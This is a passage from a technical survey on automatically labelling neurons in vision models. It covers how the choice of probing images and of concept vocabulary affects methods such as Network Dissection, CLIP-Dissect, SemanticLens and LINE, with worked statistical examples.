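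This check is weaker than it looks, partly because the datasets can use different words for the same object. For 27 of the 69 units, the Pascal label is "bus", "train", "airplane", "TV monitor" or "potted plant". The IoU of that label on ADE20K is 0.0 in all 27 cases, probably for this reason. A unit that responds to both tents and buses would then fail the check because ADE20K's word for a bus is "autobus".

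Network Dissection also can't assign a concept that covers less than about 0.02% of the dataset's area. In ADE20K, "dog" falls below this limit if dogs fill less than 4% of the area of the images that show them. The low score of "horse" for unit 239 on ADE20K (0.011) may also be due to horses covering too little of the dataset. Units with several meanings could therefore be much more common than 7 in 69.

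A cleaner experiment would keep the concept vocabulary fixed. With La Rosa and Gilpin's method, a researcher could write one list of concepts and have the same segmentation model outline them in both collections. Any remaining change in the labels would then come from the images, or from mistakes the segmentation model makes on one collection but not the other.

### Concept vectors that hardly agree

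Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept vectors for 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the combined images, one per concept on each dataset. The vectors worked well on their own datasets, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The main text gives their average cosine similarity as 0.078, while a table gives 0.087. The 32 values in the supplement have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably reports the median.

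Both numbers are close to what unrelated vectors would give. The layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within 0.04 of zero. Among the 32 concepts, "ceiling" had the highest similarity (0.267) and "rock" the lowest (−0.024).

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the datasets' make-up are responsible, and point to base rates such as those for dogs. Base rates can't be the whole cause, because chairs are about equally common in both datasets (16.7% in ADE20K and 13.5% in Pascal), yet the two "chair" vectors have a similarity of only 0.034.

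The objects' surroundings are a more likely explanation for why the two datasets give different vectors for the same concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a classifier can recognise most images of a concept from the things that usually accompany it. The two "sofa" vectors each reach an AUC above 0.9 on their own images, but their cosine similarity is −0.009. If sofas appear with lamps and carpets in one dataset and with cats and people in the other, each vector may represent those surroundings as much as the sofa.

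Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two different concepts from the same dataset. That is about five times the average that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for identical concepts, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and different kinds of layers.

A low cosine similarity doesn't prove that two vectors detect different things, however. What matters in use is whether they give high scores to the same images, and this depends on how the activations vary. The correlation between the scores of two vectors $v$ and $w$ is

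$$\frac{v^\top \Sigma\, w}{\sqrt{(v^\top \Sigma\, v)(w^\top \Sigma\, w)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Take three independent activations with variances of 100, 1 and 1, and the vectors $v = (0.3, 0.95, 0)$ and $w = (0.3, 0, 0.95)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.09, but the correlation of their scores is 9/9.9, or 0.91, because nearly all the variation lies along the one direction they share.

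Testing each ADE20K vector's AUC on Pascal's images, and each Pascal vector's AUC on ADE20K's, would help settle how much of the disagreement matters. So would the cosine similarity of two vectors for the same concept trained on separate halves of ADE20K, which would show how much vectors differ when the source of the images stays the same. The two measurements together would settle the question, but Ramaswamy and colleagues report neither, so their concept vectors are weaker evidence for the effect of the dataset than their class explanations and unit labels are.

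### CLIP-Dissect with three sets of images

CLIP-Dissect takes probing images and concept words as separate inputs, so a test can change only the images. Oikarinen and Weng ran such a test in 2022 on the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit's correct label is its class name. One of their probing datasets was the CIFAR-100 training set, which has 50,000 images of only 32 × 32 pixels in 100 classes. The table shows the share of the 1,000 output units that received exactly the right class name. It also shows, for a vocabulary of 20,000 common words, how similar the labels were to the class names, as measured by the text encoder mpnet.

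| Probing dataset | Images | Correct with 1,000 class names | Similarity with 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (training) | 50,000 | 46.2% | 0.37 |
| Broden | 63,305 | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| ImageNet (validation) | 50,000 | 95.0% | 0.53 |
| ImageNet (validation) and Broden | 113,305 | 95.4% | 0.52 |

Changing the probing images while keeping the model, the words and the similarity measure fixed changes the accuracy by 49 percentage points. The number of images can't explain this, because Broden is larger than ImageNet's validation set but gives lower accuracy. The effect isn't specific to SoftWPMI either. Oikarinen and Weng also tried a measure that compares how the unit and the word rank the images, and its accuracy was 36.3% with CIFAR-100, 57.5% with Broden and 89.8% with ImageNet.

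These collections differ in image size as well as in the concepts they cover. CIFAR-100's images are so small that the ResNet-50 and CLIP probably both handle them badly, even when they show things that ImageNet has classes for. ImageNet's validation set is also the best possible match for the ResNet-50's output units, with exactly 50 images for each. Hidden units aren't guaranteed to have matching images, so their labels may gain less from ImageNet images than the table suggests.

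#### Naming dogs without pictures of dogs

Oikarinen and Weng present one result that seems to show that gaps in the probing images are harmless. CLIP-Dissect correctly named 46 of 118 dog-breed units (39%) and 22 of 59 bird units (37%) with CIFAR-100 as the probing dataset, even though CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds. Guessing among the 118 breeds would be right less than 1% of the time.

If these units belong to the same run as the 46.2% in the table, the method named about 48% of the other 823 units correctly. Its accuracy on the dog and bird units would then be only about ten percentage points lower, even though CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds. This gap doesn't compare present concepts with absent ones, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 classes and most of the other 823 concepts are also missing or nearly missing from it.

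The method can name a concept that is absent from the probing images because it compares a unit's responses to those images with CLIP's scores for the concept's name on the same images. The unit for the little blue heron responds somewhat to pictures that look a little like herons, and CLIP gives the words "little blue heron" a slightly higher score on those pictures. In Oikarinen and Weng's example, the top images for two heron units show dolphins and dinosaurs.

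SoftWPMI penalizes words that fit other units equally well, so it can label a unit "little blue heron" even when the unit's top image shows a dolphin. Suppose each unit had one top image instead of 100, and this unit's image showed a dolphin. CLIP might give "killer whale" a probability of 20% on that image and "little blue heron" only 0.2%. If the averages over all units' top images are 1% for "killer whale" and 0.005% for "little blue heron", then "killer whale" is 20 times as probable as usual and "little blue heron" 40 times. SoftWPMI with the published settings is the logarithm of this ratio, so "little blue heron" gets the higher score and becomes the label.

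There are reasons not to rely on this method. It got 72 of the dog breeds and 37 of the birds wrong, and its wrong labels look no different from its correct ones. The task was also easy in one respect, because every unit had a matching name in a list of 1,000. A hidden unit may respond to something that no name fits as neatly, and a longer list has more names that could wrongly seem to match.

Most importantly, nobody can check a label against the probing images if none of them show the concept it names. If the dataset contains no herons, for example, you can't compute an AUC or IoU for "heron." The label is a guess that depends on which things CLIP represents as visually similar, and showing the model a picture of a heron would test it directly.

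### How far chance alone can move a score

Two random samples of images from the same source will also give slightly different scores, and sometimes different labels. In December 2025, Yan and colleagues worked out how large these differences can be, starting from an analogy with machine learning.

Yan and colleagues call labelling the inverse of learning. A learning algorithm searches many possible networks for one whose outputs match fixed labels, such as "cat", on the training images, while a labelling method searches many possible concepts for one that matches a fixed unit's activations on the probing images. In both cases, the best match is chosen on a sample but is meant to hold for the source of that sample.

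The analysis then proceeds in three steps.

1. For one concept, find a margin $r(\delta)$ such that the similarity measured on the probing dataset, $\mathrm{sim}(f, c; D)$, differs from the true similarity on the source, $\mathrm{sim}(f, c)$, by more than $r(\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$.
2. Divide $\delta$ by the number of concepts $|C|$. The margin $r(\delta/|C|)$ then holds for every concept at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, because the chances of the separate errors add up to at most $\delta$.
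3. Compare the chosen label $\hat{c}$ with the truly best one $c^*$. The chosen label may look better than it is by $r$, and the best label may look worse than it is by $r$, so

$$\mathrm{sim}(f, \hat{c}) \ge \mathrm{sim}(f, c^*) - 2\,r(\delta/|C|)$$

This requires a finite vocabulary and images drawn independently from the source. The margin depends on the similarity measure:

| Measure | Margin $r(\delta)$ | What makes it small |
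|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)\,/\,2\lvert D\rvert}$ | many images |
| AUC | $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)\,/\,2\rho(1-\rho)\lvert D\rvert}$ | many images with the concept and many without |
| IoU | $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)\,/\,2n}$ | many images in which the unit is active or the concept is present |

Here $\rho$ is the concept's base rate and $n$ is the number of images described in the last row. Accuracy is the share of images on which the unit is active and the concept is present, or the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

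The base rates for dogs give a worked example. For 95% confidence, $\log(2/0.05)$ is 3.69. ADE20K has 19,733 images and a base rate of 0.005, so the margin for the AUC of "dog" is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.69}{2 \times 0.005 \times 0.995 \times 19{,}733}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{196}} \approx 0.14$$

Pascal has about half as many images, but its base rate of 0.12 reduces the margin to 0.04. For the IoU figures below, the unit is active on 5% of the images.

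| Margin for "dog", 95% confidence | ADE20K | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| IoU | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| AUC | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| AUC, if the margins of 1,197 concepts must all hold | 0.23 | 0.07 |

For a rare concept, the margin for AUC depends almost entirely on how many images contain it. Adding 10,000 random pictures of rooms and streets to ADE20K would add about 50 dogs and narrow the margin for dogs only from 0.14 to 0.11. These are worst-case margins, and the typical error is smaller.

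Accuracy has the narrowest margin, but it is a poor measure because it barely depends on the concept. A unit that never activates agrees with the label "dog" on 99.5% of ADE20K's images. When Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of a concept's labels, accuracy showed no drop for a scene classifier's output units or for the units in its last block. IoU dropped for 57% of the output units and nearly all the units in the last block.

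Yan and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated data. They drew 1,000 random datasets of each size and recorded the error that 95% of the datasets stayed below. When a concept appeared in 5% of images, accuracy converged fastest as the datasets grew, followed by AUC, while IoU, precision and recall were slower. When a concept appeared in 0.1% of images, AUC and recall became much less reliable than IoU and precision. Yan and colleagues suggest switching to another measure for concepts this rare.

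In the rare case, the errors of IoU and precision are low in absolute terms but can be large relative to the true values. The simulated unit is active on 5% of all images and on 90% of the images that contain the concept. Because the concept is rare, the unit's true IoU and precision are both only about 0.018. An error of 0.01 would be more than half of that IoU, though it would be small for a recall of 0.9.

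Another simulation used 1,000 candidate concepts with base rates from 0.01% to 10% and measured how much worse the chosen concept was than the best one. This loss was proportional to one over the square root of the number of images, as the formulas predict, so halving it takes four times as many images.

Real labels also change with the number of images. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 ImageNet images. One unit's labels were "merchandising", "slogan", "signage" and "signage". The researchers say labels become more accurate with more images, which is plausible, but they give only a few examples as evidence.

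### Resampling the probing images

Yan and colleagues resample the probing dataset 100 times and collect the set of labels each unit receives. These sets show which other labels a unit might have received, while the margins measure only how wrong a score can be. The method is a *bootstrap*, a standard statistical technique that treats the existing sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. Each new dataset is as large as the original, but every image is put back before the next draw, so some images appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.

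If "dog" is the label in 60 runs, "pet" in 25, "puppy" in 12 and "wolf" in 3, the set is "dog", "pet" and "puppy". The procedure works with any labelling method. It also takes little computing time, because the model and CLIP process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on the ConvNeXt network, 100 runs added about 30% to the computing time with Broden's vocabulary, but more than doubled it with 20,000 words.

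Yan and colleagues applied the bootstrap to three networks. The table gives the average share of runs in which a unit received its most frequent label, and the average number of labels needed to account for 90% of runs.

| Network | Network Dissection: top label | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Network Dissection: labels | CLIP-Dissect: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
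| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 27.8% | 53.7% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

So even when the images all come from the same dataset, the label that CLIP-Dissect returns in a single run would be returned in only half to two thirds of runs. Network Dissection is more stable on the ResNet-50. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses the position of the activation within the image. But position is also available on ConvNeXt, where Network Dissection is by far the less stable method, so position can't be the only factor.

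Their lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label requires more than that the vocabulary includes it. The right label must also beat every other label by some lead $\Delta$ on the source of the images. The probability $p$ that one run picks a wrong label then follows from setting the margin equal to half the lead:

$$r(p/|C|) = \Delta/2$$

If $p$ is 1% and the set accounts for exactly 95 of 100 runs, the probability that the set contains the right label is at least 99.7% under their formula. With a $p$ of 5%, that lower bound falls to 44%.

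For rare concepts, the formula usually guarantees nothing. With 50,000 images, 20,000 words and AUC as the measure, a lead of 0.11 is enough to bring $p$ down to 1% if every word has a base rate of 5%. If the base rate is 0.1%, the right label would need a lead of more than 0.65 before the formula guarantees anything, but useful AUC values only run from 0.5 to 1, so the lead can't exceed 0.5.

The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent samples from the source, although they all reuse the images of a single dataset. If that dataset contains misleading pictures, most of the runs will include them. The share of runs that agree therefore usefully describes how firmly the images support a label, but the exact percentages in the guarantee are not very reliable.

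### What resampling cannot find

Labels tend to vary across bootstrap runs when the probing images barely cover a concept. If a label depends on a single image, about 37% of the runs lack that image and will probably produce another label. If the dataset has five images of the concept, fewer than 1% of the runs lack all five. If it has none, every run lacks them, so their absence causes no variation in the label.

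For the microscope unit whose highest activations fall on kettles, the bootstrap may choose "kettle" in all 100 runs. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the theorem defines the right label as the one that best matches the unit on the source of the images. If that source contains no microscopes, "kettle" is the right label under this definition.

For the missing concept, "microscope", accuracy and IoU have the same narrow margins as before, and an IoU of exactly 0 looks like firm evidence that the unit is unrelated to microscopes. The margin for AUC, however, grows without limit as the base rate approaches zero, and at zero AUC is undefined. AUC is safer in this respect, since a researcher can't mistake an undefined value for a low one.

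Chance can't explain the contrast between ADE20K and Pascal either. If the two were random samples from one source, their base rates for dogs would differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, but they differ by 11.5 points. Because they come from different sources, resampling either one many times would measure how stable its own labels are, but it would never change unit 257's label from "tent" to "bus" if the ADE20K annotations don't contain the word "bus".

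Only a second source of images can reveal such differences. The best-known example comes from a language model, BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activate individual neurons. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to the meaning of songs when they used questions from Quora. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates of historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

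Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per BERT neuron across four collections of text. People agreed that the top ten sentences shared a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random sentences. But random directions in the layer's activations produced patterns just as often as neurons did. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning, and the researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other anyway. The same may well be true of image collections as different as ADE20K and Pascal.

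### Matching the training images or looking beyond them

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the last layer of a scene classifier on the probing images to reproduce the original classifier's predictions. The retrained classifier agreed with the original on 63.7% of Pascal images and 75.7% of ADE20K images. A bird classifier tested the same way on images from its own dataset reached 89.3% agreement.

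They treat these numbers as strict upper limits on how much of the model an explanation from each dataset could capture. That is too strong, because dataset size also affects them. If they trained on 60% of the images, as in their other experiments, Pascal provided about 17 images per scene class and ADE20K about 32. Some of the disagreement would probably disappear with more images from the same source. The order of the three results is still consistent with Pascal resembling Places365 least.

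The CLIP-Dissect results support the advice more directly, since ImageNet's validation images gave by far the most accurate labels for an ImageNet classifier. When the probing images match the model's usual inputs, concepts also appear about as often as they do in those inputs, so a concept's score reflects how the unit behaves on them.

Probing images that match the training data also reproduce its coincidences. Yan and colleagues give the example of a unit in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect clouded lungs but actually responds to a particular hospital's markings. If 90% of the X-rays with clouded lungs and 5% of those with clear lungs carried the marking, a unit that responded only to the marking would separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.925, counting ties as half. The AUC would fall to 0.5 on X-rays where the marking was equally common in both groups.

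Adding more images from the same hospitals would only confirm the wrong label. Adding ordinary images would also fail to reveal triggers that such images never contain, such as the smiley emoji that Casper and colleagues planted in an ImageNet classifier. Finding unexpected behaviour requires images that differ from the model's training data, either by containing new things or by separating things that usually appear together.

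The right probing images depend on the claim being tested. Researchers need images like those the model will process in normal use, which may differ from its training images, to describe what a unit does there. They need a much wider range of images to show that a unit detects a concept and nothing else.

Adding Broden to ImageNet's validation images left CLIP-Dissect's accuracy practically unchanged (95.4% compared with 95.0%) on the units whose labels can be checked. Mixing datasets is riskier for Network Dissection, because extra images change both the threshold for the top 0.5% of activations and the share of the area that each concept covers.

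It is safer to label each unit once with matching images and once with a broader set, keeping the vocabulary fixed and running the bootstrap on both sets. If a label changes between the sets but is stable within each, chance is an unlikely cause. The unit probably has several meanings, or one set lacks what it responds to. Comparing its highest activation on each set with a common reference level can help to tell which.

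## Choosing a concept vocabulary

A labelling method has to pick a word from its vocabulary, so if the right word is missing, it gives the unit a related one, as when the pet unit became a "dog" unit. The substitute often still scores well. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that three methods labelled the same ResNet-50 unit "terrapin", "turtle" and "python". All three labels have an AUC of 0.99, so a vocabulary with any one of these words would produce a high-scoring label.

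Gaps in the concept vocabulary are easier to fix than gaps in the probing images, because you can add a word to CLIP-Dissect by adding a line to a text file. It is harder to find out which words are missing and how much harm unnecessary words do.

### Measuring vocabulary coverage

Vocabulary coverage needs a rule for when a label is adequate. With a threshold, it is

$$\mathrm{coverage}(C; q, \tau) = \frac{\left|\{u \in U : \max_{c \in C} q(u, c) \ge \tau\}\right|}{|U|}$$

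where $C$ is the vocabulary, $U$ the set of units, $q(u,c)$ a measure of how well concept $c$ describes unit $u$, and $\tau$ the lowest score that counts as adequate. A unit whose best word falls below $\tau$ stays unlabelled.

People would be the best judges of $q$, but they can't compare thousands of units with 20,000 words each. In practice, $q$ is the labelling method's own score, and people check a sample. Oikarinen and Weng used such a check to set a cut-off for CLIP-Dissect's score. With that cut-off, vocabulary coverage was about 70% for their scene classifier and 78% for their object classifier. However, labels that missed the cut-off still got an average rating of 0.53 out of 1, so the cut-off excludes many reasonable labels.

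*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) provides a second rule. SemanticLens takes about 30 image patches that strongly activate a unit, turns each into a vector with a CLIP-like network, and averages the vectors. It then compares the average with the text vectors of every word in the list and of an empty prompt, which is the sentence template without a concept. If no word matches better than the empty prompt, the unit gets no label. This threshold needs no human ratings, but it stays fixed as words are added to the list, while the best match can only rise. Adding nonsense words would therefore never lower the measured coverage and might well raise it.

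A shuffled control tests whether the threshold is too lenient for the length of the concept list. It randomly reassigns each unit's activations to the images, runs the labelling method again, and counts the units that still pass the threshold. For example, if a list covers 78% of the real units and 30% of the shuffled ones, it needs a stricter threshold.

Coverage also varies between layers. Oikarinen and Weng's raters judged 50 random units from each of five layers. The average rating was about 0.8 in the first layer of both networks, but only 0.41 in the third block of the scene classifier. The two raters agreed on 68.4% of the units. In a larger survey, crowd workers gave the real labels 3.57 out of 5 and randomly chosen words 2.61, so people rate even wrong labels fairly generously.

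None of these ratings separates a poor list from a poor search through the list. To do that, people could describe each unit in their own words before they see any label, and then look for their description in the vocabulary. Suppose they do this for 100 units:

| Outcome | Units |
|---|---|
| The method's label fits | 60 |
| The label doesn't fit, but another word in the list does | 15 |
| Only a word outside the list fits | 15 |
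| Nobody finds a description that fits | 10 |

The method labels 60% of units correctly, but the vocabulary has a suitable word for 75% of all units, or 83% of those that have a description. A longer list could help only the 15 units whose word is missing. The 15 units that are mislabeled despite having a suitable word in the list need a better similarity measure or better images.

### The same images with five vocabularies

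Oikarinen and Weng used ImageNet's validation images to run CLIP-Dissect on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, and changed only the concept vocabulary between runs. The table shows how similar the labels were to the true class names, measured with two text encoders.

| Vocabulary | Words | Similarity (mpnet) | Similarity (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | about 1,200 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
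| Common English words | 3,000 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Common English words | 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The best vocabulary is also the shortest, so its advantage can't come from size. It contains the exact answer for every unit. With it, CLIP-Dissect names 95% of the units exactly, each scoring 1. For the average to be 0.97, the remaining 5% must score about 0.49, slightly below the average for labels from the 20,000 common words. The method therefore usually finds the right word when the vocabulary contains it, but its wrong labels are no closer to the correct answer than labels from a general list.

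Nobody can repeat this for hidden units, because they would have to know the correct concept already to be certain the list contained it. The figure for 20,000 words is probably a better guide to results for hidden units.

Broden's words do as well as a list of common words two and a half times as long. All of Broden's words name something visible, whereas a list of common words includes "however" and "Tuesday". Among the common-word lists, the similarity rises by about 0.03 for each doubling between 3,000 and 10,000 words, and by 0.06 from 10,000 to 20,000. The curve isn't flattening, so 20,000 common words are probably too few for these units. Names of particular animals and tools come late in a list sorted by frequency, and many ImageNet classes have names of two or more words, such as "sea lion", which no list of single words can contain.

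The words matter at least as much as the images for these units. Replacing CIFAR-100 with ImageNet's validation images raised the mpnet similarity by 0.16, while replacing Broden's words with the class names raised it by 0.55.

How much of the shortfall is due to the list can be worked out from text alone. For each output unit, find the word in the vocabulary that is closest to the true name $t_u$, whether or not the method chose it:

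$$\mathrm{ceiling}(C) = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \max_{c \in C} \mathrm{sim}(c, t_u)$$

No labelling method can score above the ceiling set by its word list. If the ceiling for 20,000 words were 0.80, then 0.20 of the shortfall would come from the vocabulary and 0.27 from the method failing to select the best word available. Oikarinen and Weng don't report the ceiling, but computing it takes only a text encoder and a few minutes.

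The same idea can be used to test whether any vocabulary is large enough. The test keeps the images and units fixed, labels the units with random subsets containing 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the words, and plots the labels' scores against subset size. More words of the same kind would help only if the curve is still rising at 100%. The subsets should be random rather than chosen by word frequency, because the 3,000 most common words differ in kind from the next 17,000. Hidden units have no true names to compare the labels with, so the labels have to be scored on images that weren't used to choose them. Scores on the same images would rise with the length of the list even if the extra words were useless.

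A flat curve does not measure coverage of other kinds of words. For example, the curve for a list of animal names can level off even though the list contains no colour words.

### Searching outside the list

LINE, a method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, starts from ImageNet's class names and searches beyond them, so its results give an estimate of how often a list lacks the best word. The best concept came from outside the starting list for 25% of units on average, and for 44% in the most extreme case.

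Another version of the method chose labels only from the starting list. The next table compares the two versions, averaged over six models. The activation difference is how much more strongly the unit responds to generated images of its label than to ordinary images, measured in standard deviations. The correlation is between the unit's activation and SigLIP's score for how well the label fits each image, across a full dataset of real images.

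| | AUC | Activation difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list only | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.045 |
| With the search | 0.95 | 3.7 | 0.047 |

The search finds labels whose generated pictures excite the unit more, but these labels are hardly better at predicting how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. On three of the six models, the starting list alone predicted those responses better. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the search's scoring rule, which rewards high activation, as the first two measures do. So for a good part of the 25%, the starting list may have contained an adequate word, though not the one whose pictures excite the unit most.

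They tested the effect of list length on 50 units per model by randomly cutting the starting list to 10%, or 100 names. AUC fell by at most 0.06, and the language model supplied a larger share of the winning labels, up to 58%. The small drop in AUC is weak evidence that the starting list barely matters, because AUC is close to its maximum of 1 and has little room to show a difference. If activations with and without the concept followed bell curves of equal width, an activation difference of 3.7 would give an AUC of 0.996. The activation difference fell by 21% to 34%, so the search only partly made up for the missing names.

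It can also fail outright when the starting words are unrelated to what the unit responds to. One of the units behind a classifier's "bathing cap" answer was labelled "graduation attire", but images of graduation attire activated it less than images that another method had optimised for the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this partly to the unrelated starting words and partly to the unit being hard to describe. ImageNet has classes for academic gowns and mortarboards, so the label probably generalises two starting words that happened to score slightly higher than the rest.

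Even a successful search stays near its starting point. For the unit that went from "pool table" to "weightlifting", the language model proposed "weightlifting" in the third of ten rounds, and its next seven proposals were all about bars, iron and weights. Although "pool table" had the best score in the starting list, the search never tested whether the unit also responds to other games or other tables.

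### Where the words come from

Researchers have built vocabularies in at least six ways.

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Broden | every new word needs new annotated images |
| Common words | 20,000 English words | many name nothing visible, and longer names are missing |
| Words from captions | frequent words in MSCOCO captions | people leave much of a picture out of its caption |
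| Wikipedia classes | concept induction | the method must know which objects each image contains |
| Logical combinations | "street AND NOT car" | slow to search and hard to read |
| Free captions | MILAN | often too general |

Captions are a good source of concept words because people wrote them while looking at pictures. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses the 13,000 most frequent words in the captions of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to find the average position of words in CLIP's space. A list of frequent caption words can also serve as a vocabulary. Near-duplicates are easy to remove by going down the list from the most frequent word and dropping any word whose text vector has a cosine similarity above, say, 0.9 with a word already kept. The dropped words are worth a quick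 check, since text encoders can also place opposites close together.

Concept induction replaces the flat list with a hierarchy of classes taken from Wikipedia. It searches for a class that fits the objects in images that activate a unit but not the objects in images that don't. If the activating images show spaniels, terriers and poodles, the hierarchy can supply "dog" even though no image has that annotation. The method has far more names available than Broden, but it still starts from annotated objects, so an object nobody annotated can't contribute to the label.

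Joining concepts with logical operators can improve labels without adding words to the vocabulary. INVERT, one of the methods that Zaigrajew and colleagues compare with LINE, can join several concepts in one label. Allowing three concepts instead of one raised its average AUC from 0.82 to 0.88 and its correlation from 0.024 to 0.051. Joining LINE's three best concepts with "AND" raised the correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, with almost no change in AUC. Zaigrajew and colleagues still preferred single labels, because joined ones can be complicated or consist of synonyms. A combination also can't express something that none of its parts names, so "kettle", "metal" and "table" can't be combined to mean "microscope".

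The other problem is the number of combinations, since 20,000 words make about 200 million pairs. When Oikarinen and Weng tried two-word labels with CLIP-Dissect, they kept only the 100 best single words for each unit, which leaves about 5,000 pairs. This works if each word in the right pair fits the unit fairly well by itself.

MILAN, published in 2022, writes free captions for new units, but its training captions still act as an implicit vocabulary. It learns from captions that people wrote for the images that most activate a unit. A version trained only on units of scene classifiers described concepts like spiders poorly. In Oikarinen and Weng's test on the ImageNet classifier, MILAN's labels had an mpnet similarity of 0.28 to the class names, slightly below Network Dissection's 0.30 and well below CLIP-Dissect's result with any of the five lists. They found its descriptions often too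 general, such as "vehicles" for a bus unit.

Describe-and-Dissect, a later method, captions cropped images and uses a language model to summarise the captions. In the comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues, it had a lower average AUC than CLIP-Dissect (0.76 against 0.84) but a higher correlation with activations on ordinary images (0.041 against 0.024). A programming error affected its results on two of the six models. One of its labels was "various perched creatures". Compared with the name of a single bird species, a phrase like this fits a unit's moderate activations better but its strongest activations less well.

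For a general vision model, a sensible starting vocabulary is probably caption words with near-duplicates removed, plus multi-word names, and terms for colours, textures and materials to cover the early layers. A specialist model needs terms from its field and a labelling network that can recognise what they describe. For example, adding "pigment network" to the vocabulary doesn't help if CLIP can't recognise one.

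### Starting from the concepts you expect

Researchers often want to check whether a model relies on the right concepts, which requires a short list of expected concepts rather than an exhaustive one. Dreyer and colleagues write two such lists for a class, one of valid concepts $V$ and one of spurious concepts $S$, which appear with the class in the training images but don't define it. For "ox", the valid list includes "curved horns", "wide muzzle" and "large muscular body", and the spurious list includes "palm tree" and "watermark".

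Each unit gets a score for each list. With $\vartheta_u$ for the unit's average vector, $\vartheta_c$ for the concept's vector and $\vartheta_0$ for that of the empty prompt, the score for the valid list is

$$a_u^{\mathrm{valid}} = \max_{c \in V} \left[\cos(\vartheta_c, \vartheta_u) - \cos(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_u)\right]$$

and the score for the spurious list has $S$ in place of $V$. A separate calculation measures how much the unit contributes to the answer "ox", so that attention goes to the units that matter.

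| Valid score | Spurious score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | below 0 | the unit detects something the class should depend on |
| any | above 0 | the model may rely on a coincidence |
| below 0 | below 0 | unexpected, so someone should look at the images |

The unexpected units are the most useful result for vocabulary coverage because they show what the list lacks. In a ResNet-50, some units that mattered for "ox" matched none of the labels on the original list. Dreyer and colleagues looked at these units' top images and found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which occur with oxen in ImageNet. They then added these concepts to the list of spurious ones. In a further audit of 26 classes, every class had at least one important unit that matched no valid concept. For example, units for snow contributed to "shovel", and units for children contributed to "screwdriver".

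A longer concept list would make finding unexpected units less likely. A unit counts as unexpected only if every listed concept matches it worse than an empty prompt does, and a list of thousands of words nearly always contains one that matches slightly better. An auditor looking for unexpected units should keep the list short, or count a concept as a match only if it beats the empty prompt by a clear margin.

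The comparison can also start from a concept and look for a matching unit. Dreyer and colleagues found no unit in the ResNet-50 for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and suggest that more training data might help. But the network may instead spread the information over several units, or the CLIP-like network may not distinguish these breeds from other cattle. The probing images may also show too few of them. SemanticLens represents a unit only by the images that most activate it, so if the probing images don't include a breed, the model will seem to have no unit for it.

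### The costs of a longer list

Adding words to a vocabulary can cause problems, and synonyms are the mildest of these when the aim is to label units. If "bus", "coach" and "autobus" are all in the list, a unit's label may change from one run to the next even though the unit has not, and a count of distinct labels will make the model look more varied than it is.

Synonyms do more damage in methods that edit the model. Canizales and colleagues explain a classifier's answer by erasing concepts from its activations and checking whether the answer changes. One of their erasure methods sets the chosen concept's score to zero, keeps the scores of all other concepts in the vocabulary as they were, and otherwise changes the activations as little as possible. For a vocabulary of two concepts whose vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $\rho$, it follows from their formula that the size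 of the change is

$$\frac{|\text{score of the erased concept}|}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The change is 1.15 times the score at a similarity of 0.5, 3.2 times at 0.95, and 7.1 times at 0.99. Erasing "coach" while preserving "bus" can therefore push the activations so far from normal that the answer changes for reasons unrelated to coaches. If the two vectors are identical, the requirements contradict each other, and the formula removes only half the concept.

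Longer lists also contain more specific words, and one of these tends to get the highest score. The terrapin unit from the start of this section had an average activation of 2.85 on generated images of terrapins, 2.82 on boa constrictors and 2.15 on snakes in general. It probably responds to something these animals share, such as patterned or scaly skin. A method that looks for the highest activation will still choose "terrapin", because pictures of a broad category include some that activate the unit less. LINE's last step proposes a more general concept, but that concept rarely scores highest. Measures that use the whole dataset, such as IoU or correlation, make a narrow label less likely to score highest, because they also count images that activate the unit but don't fit the label.

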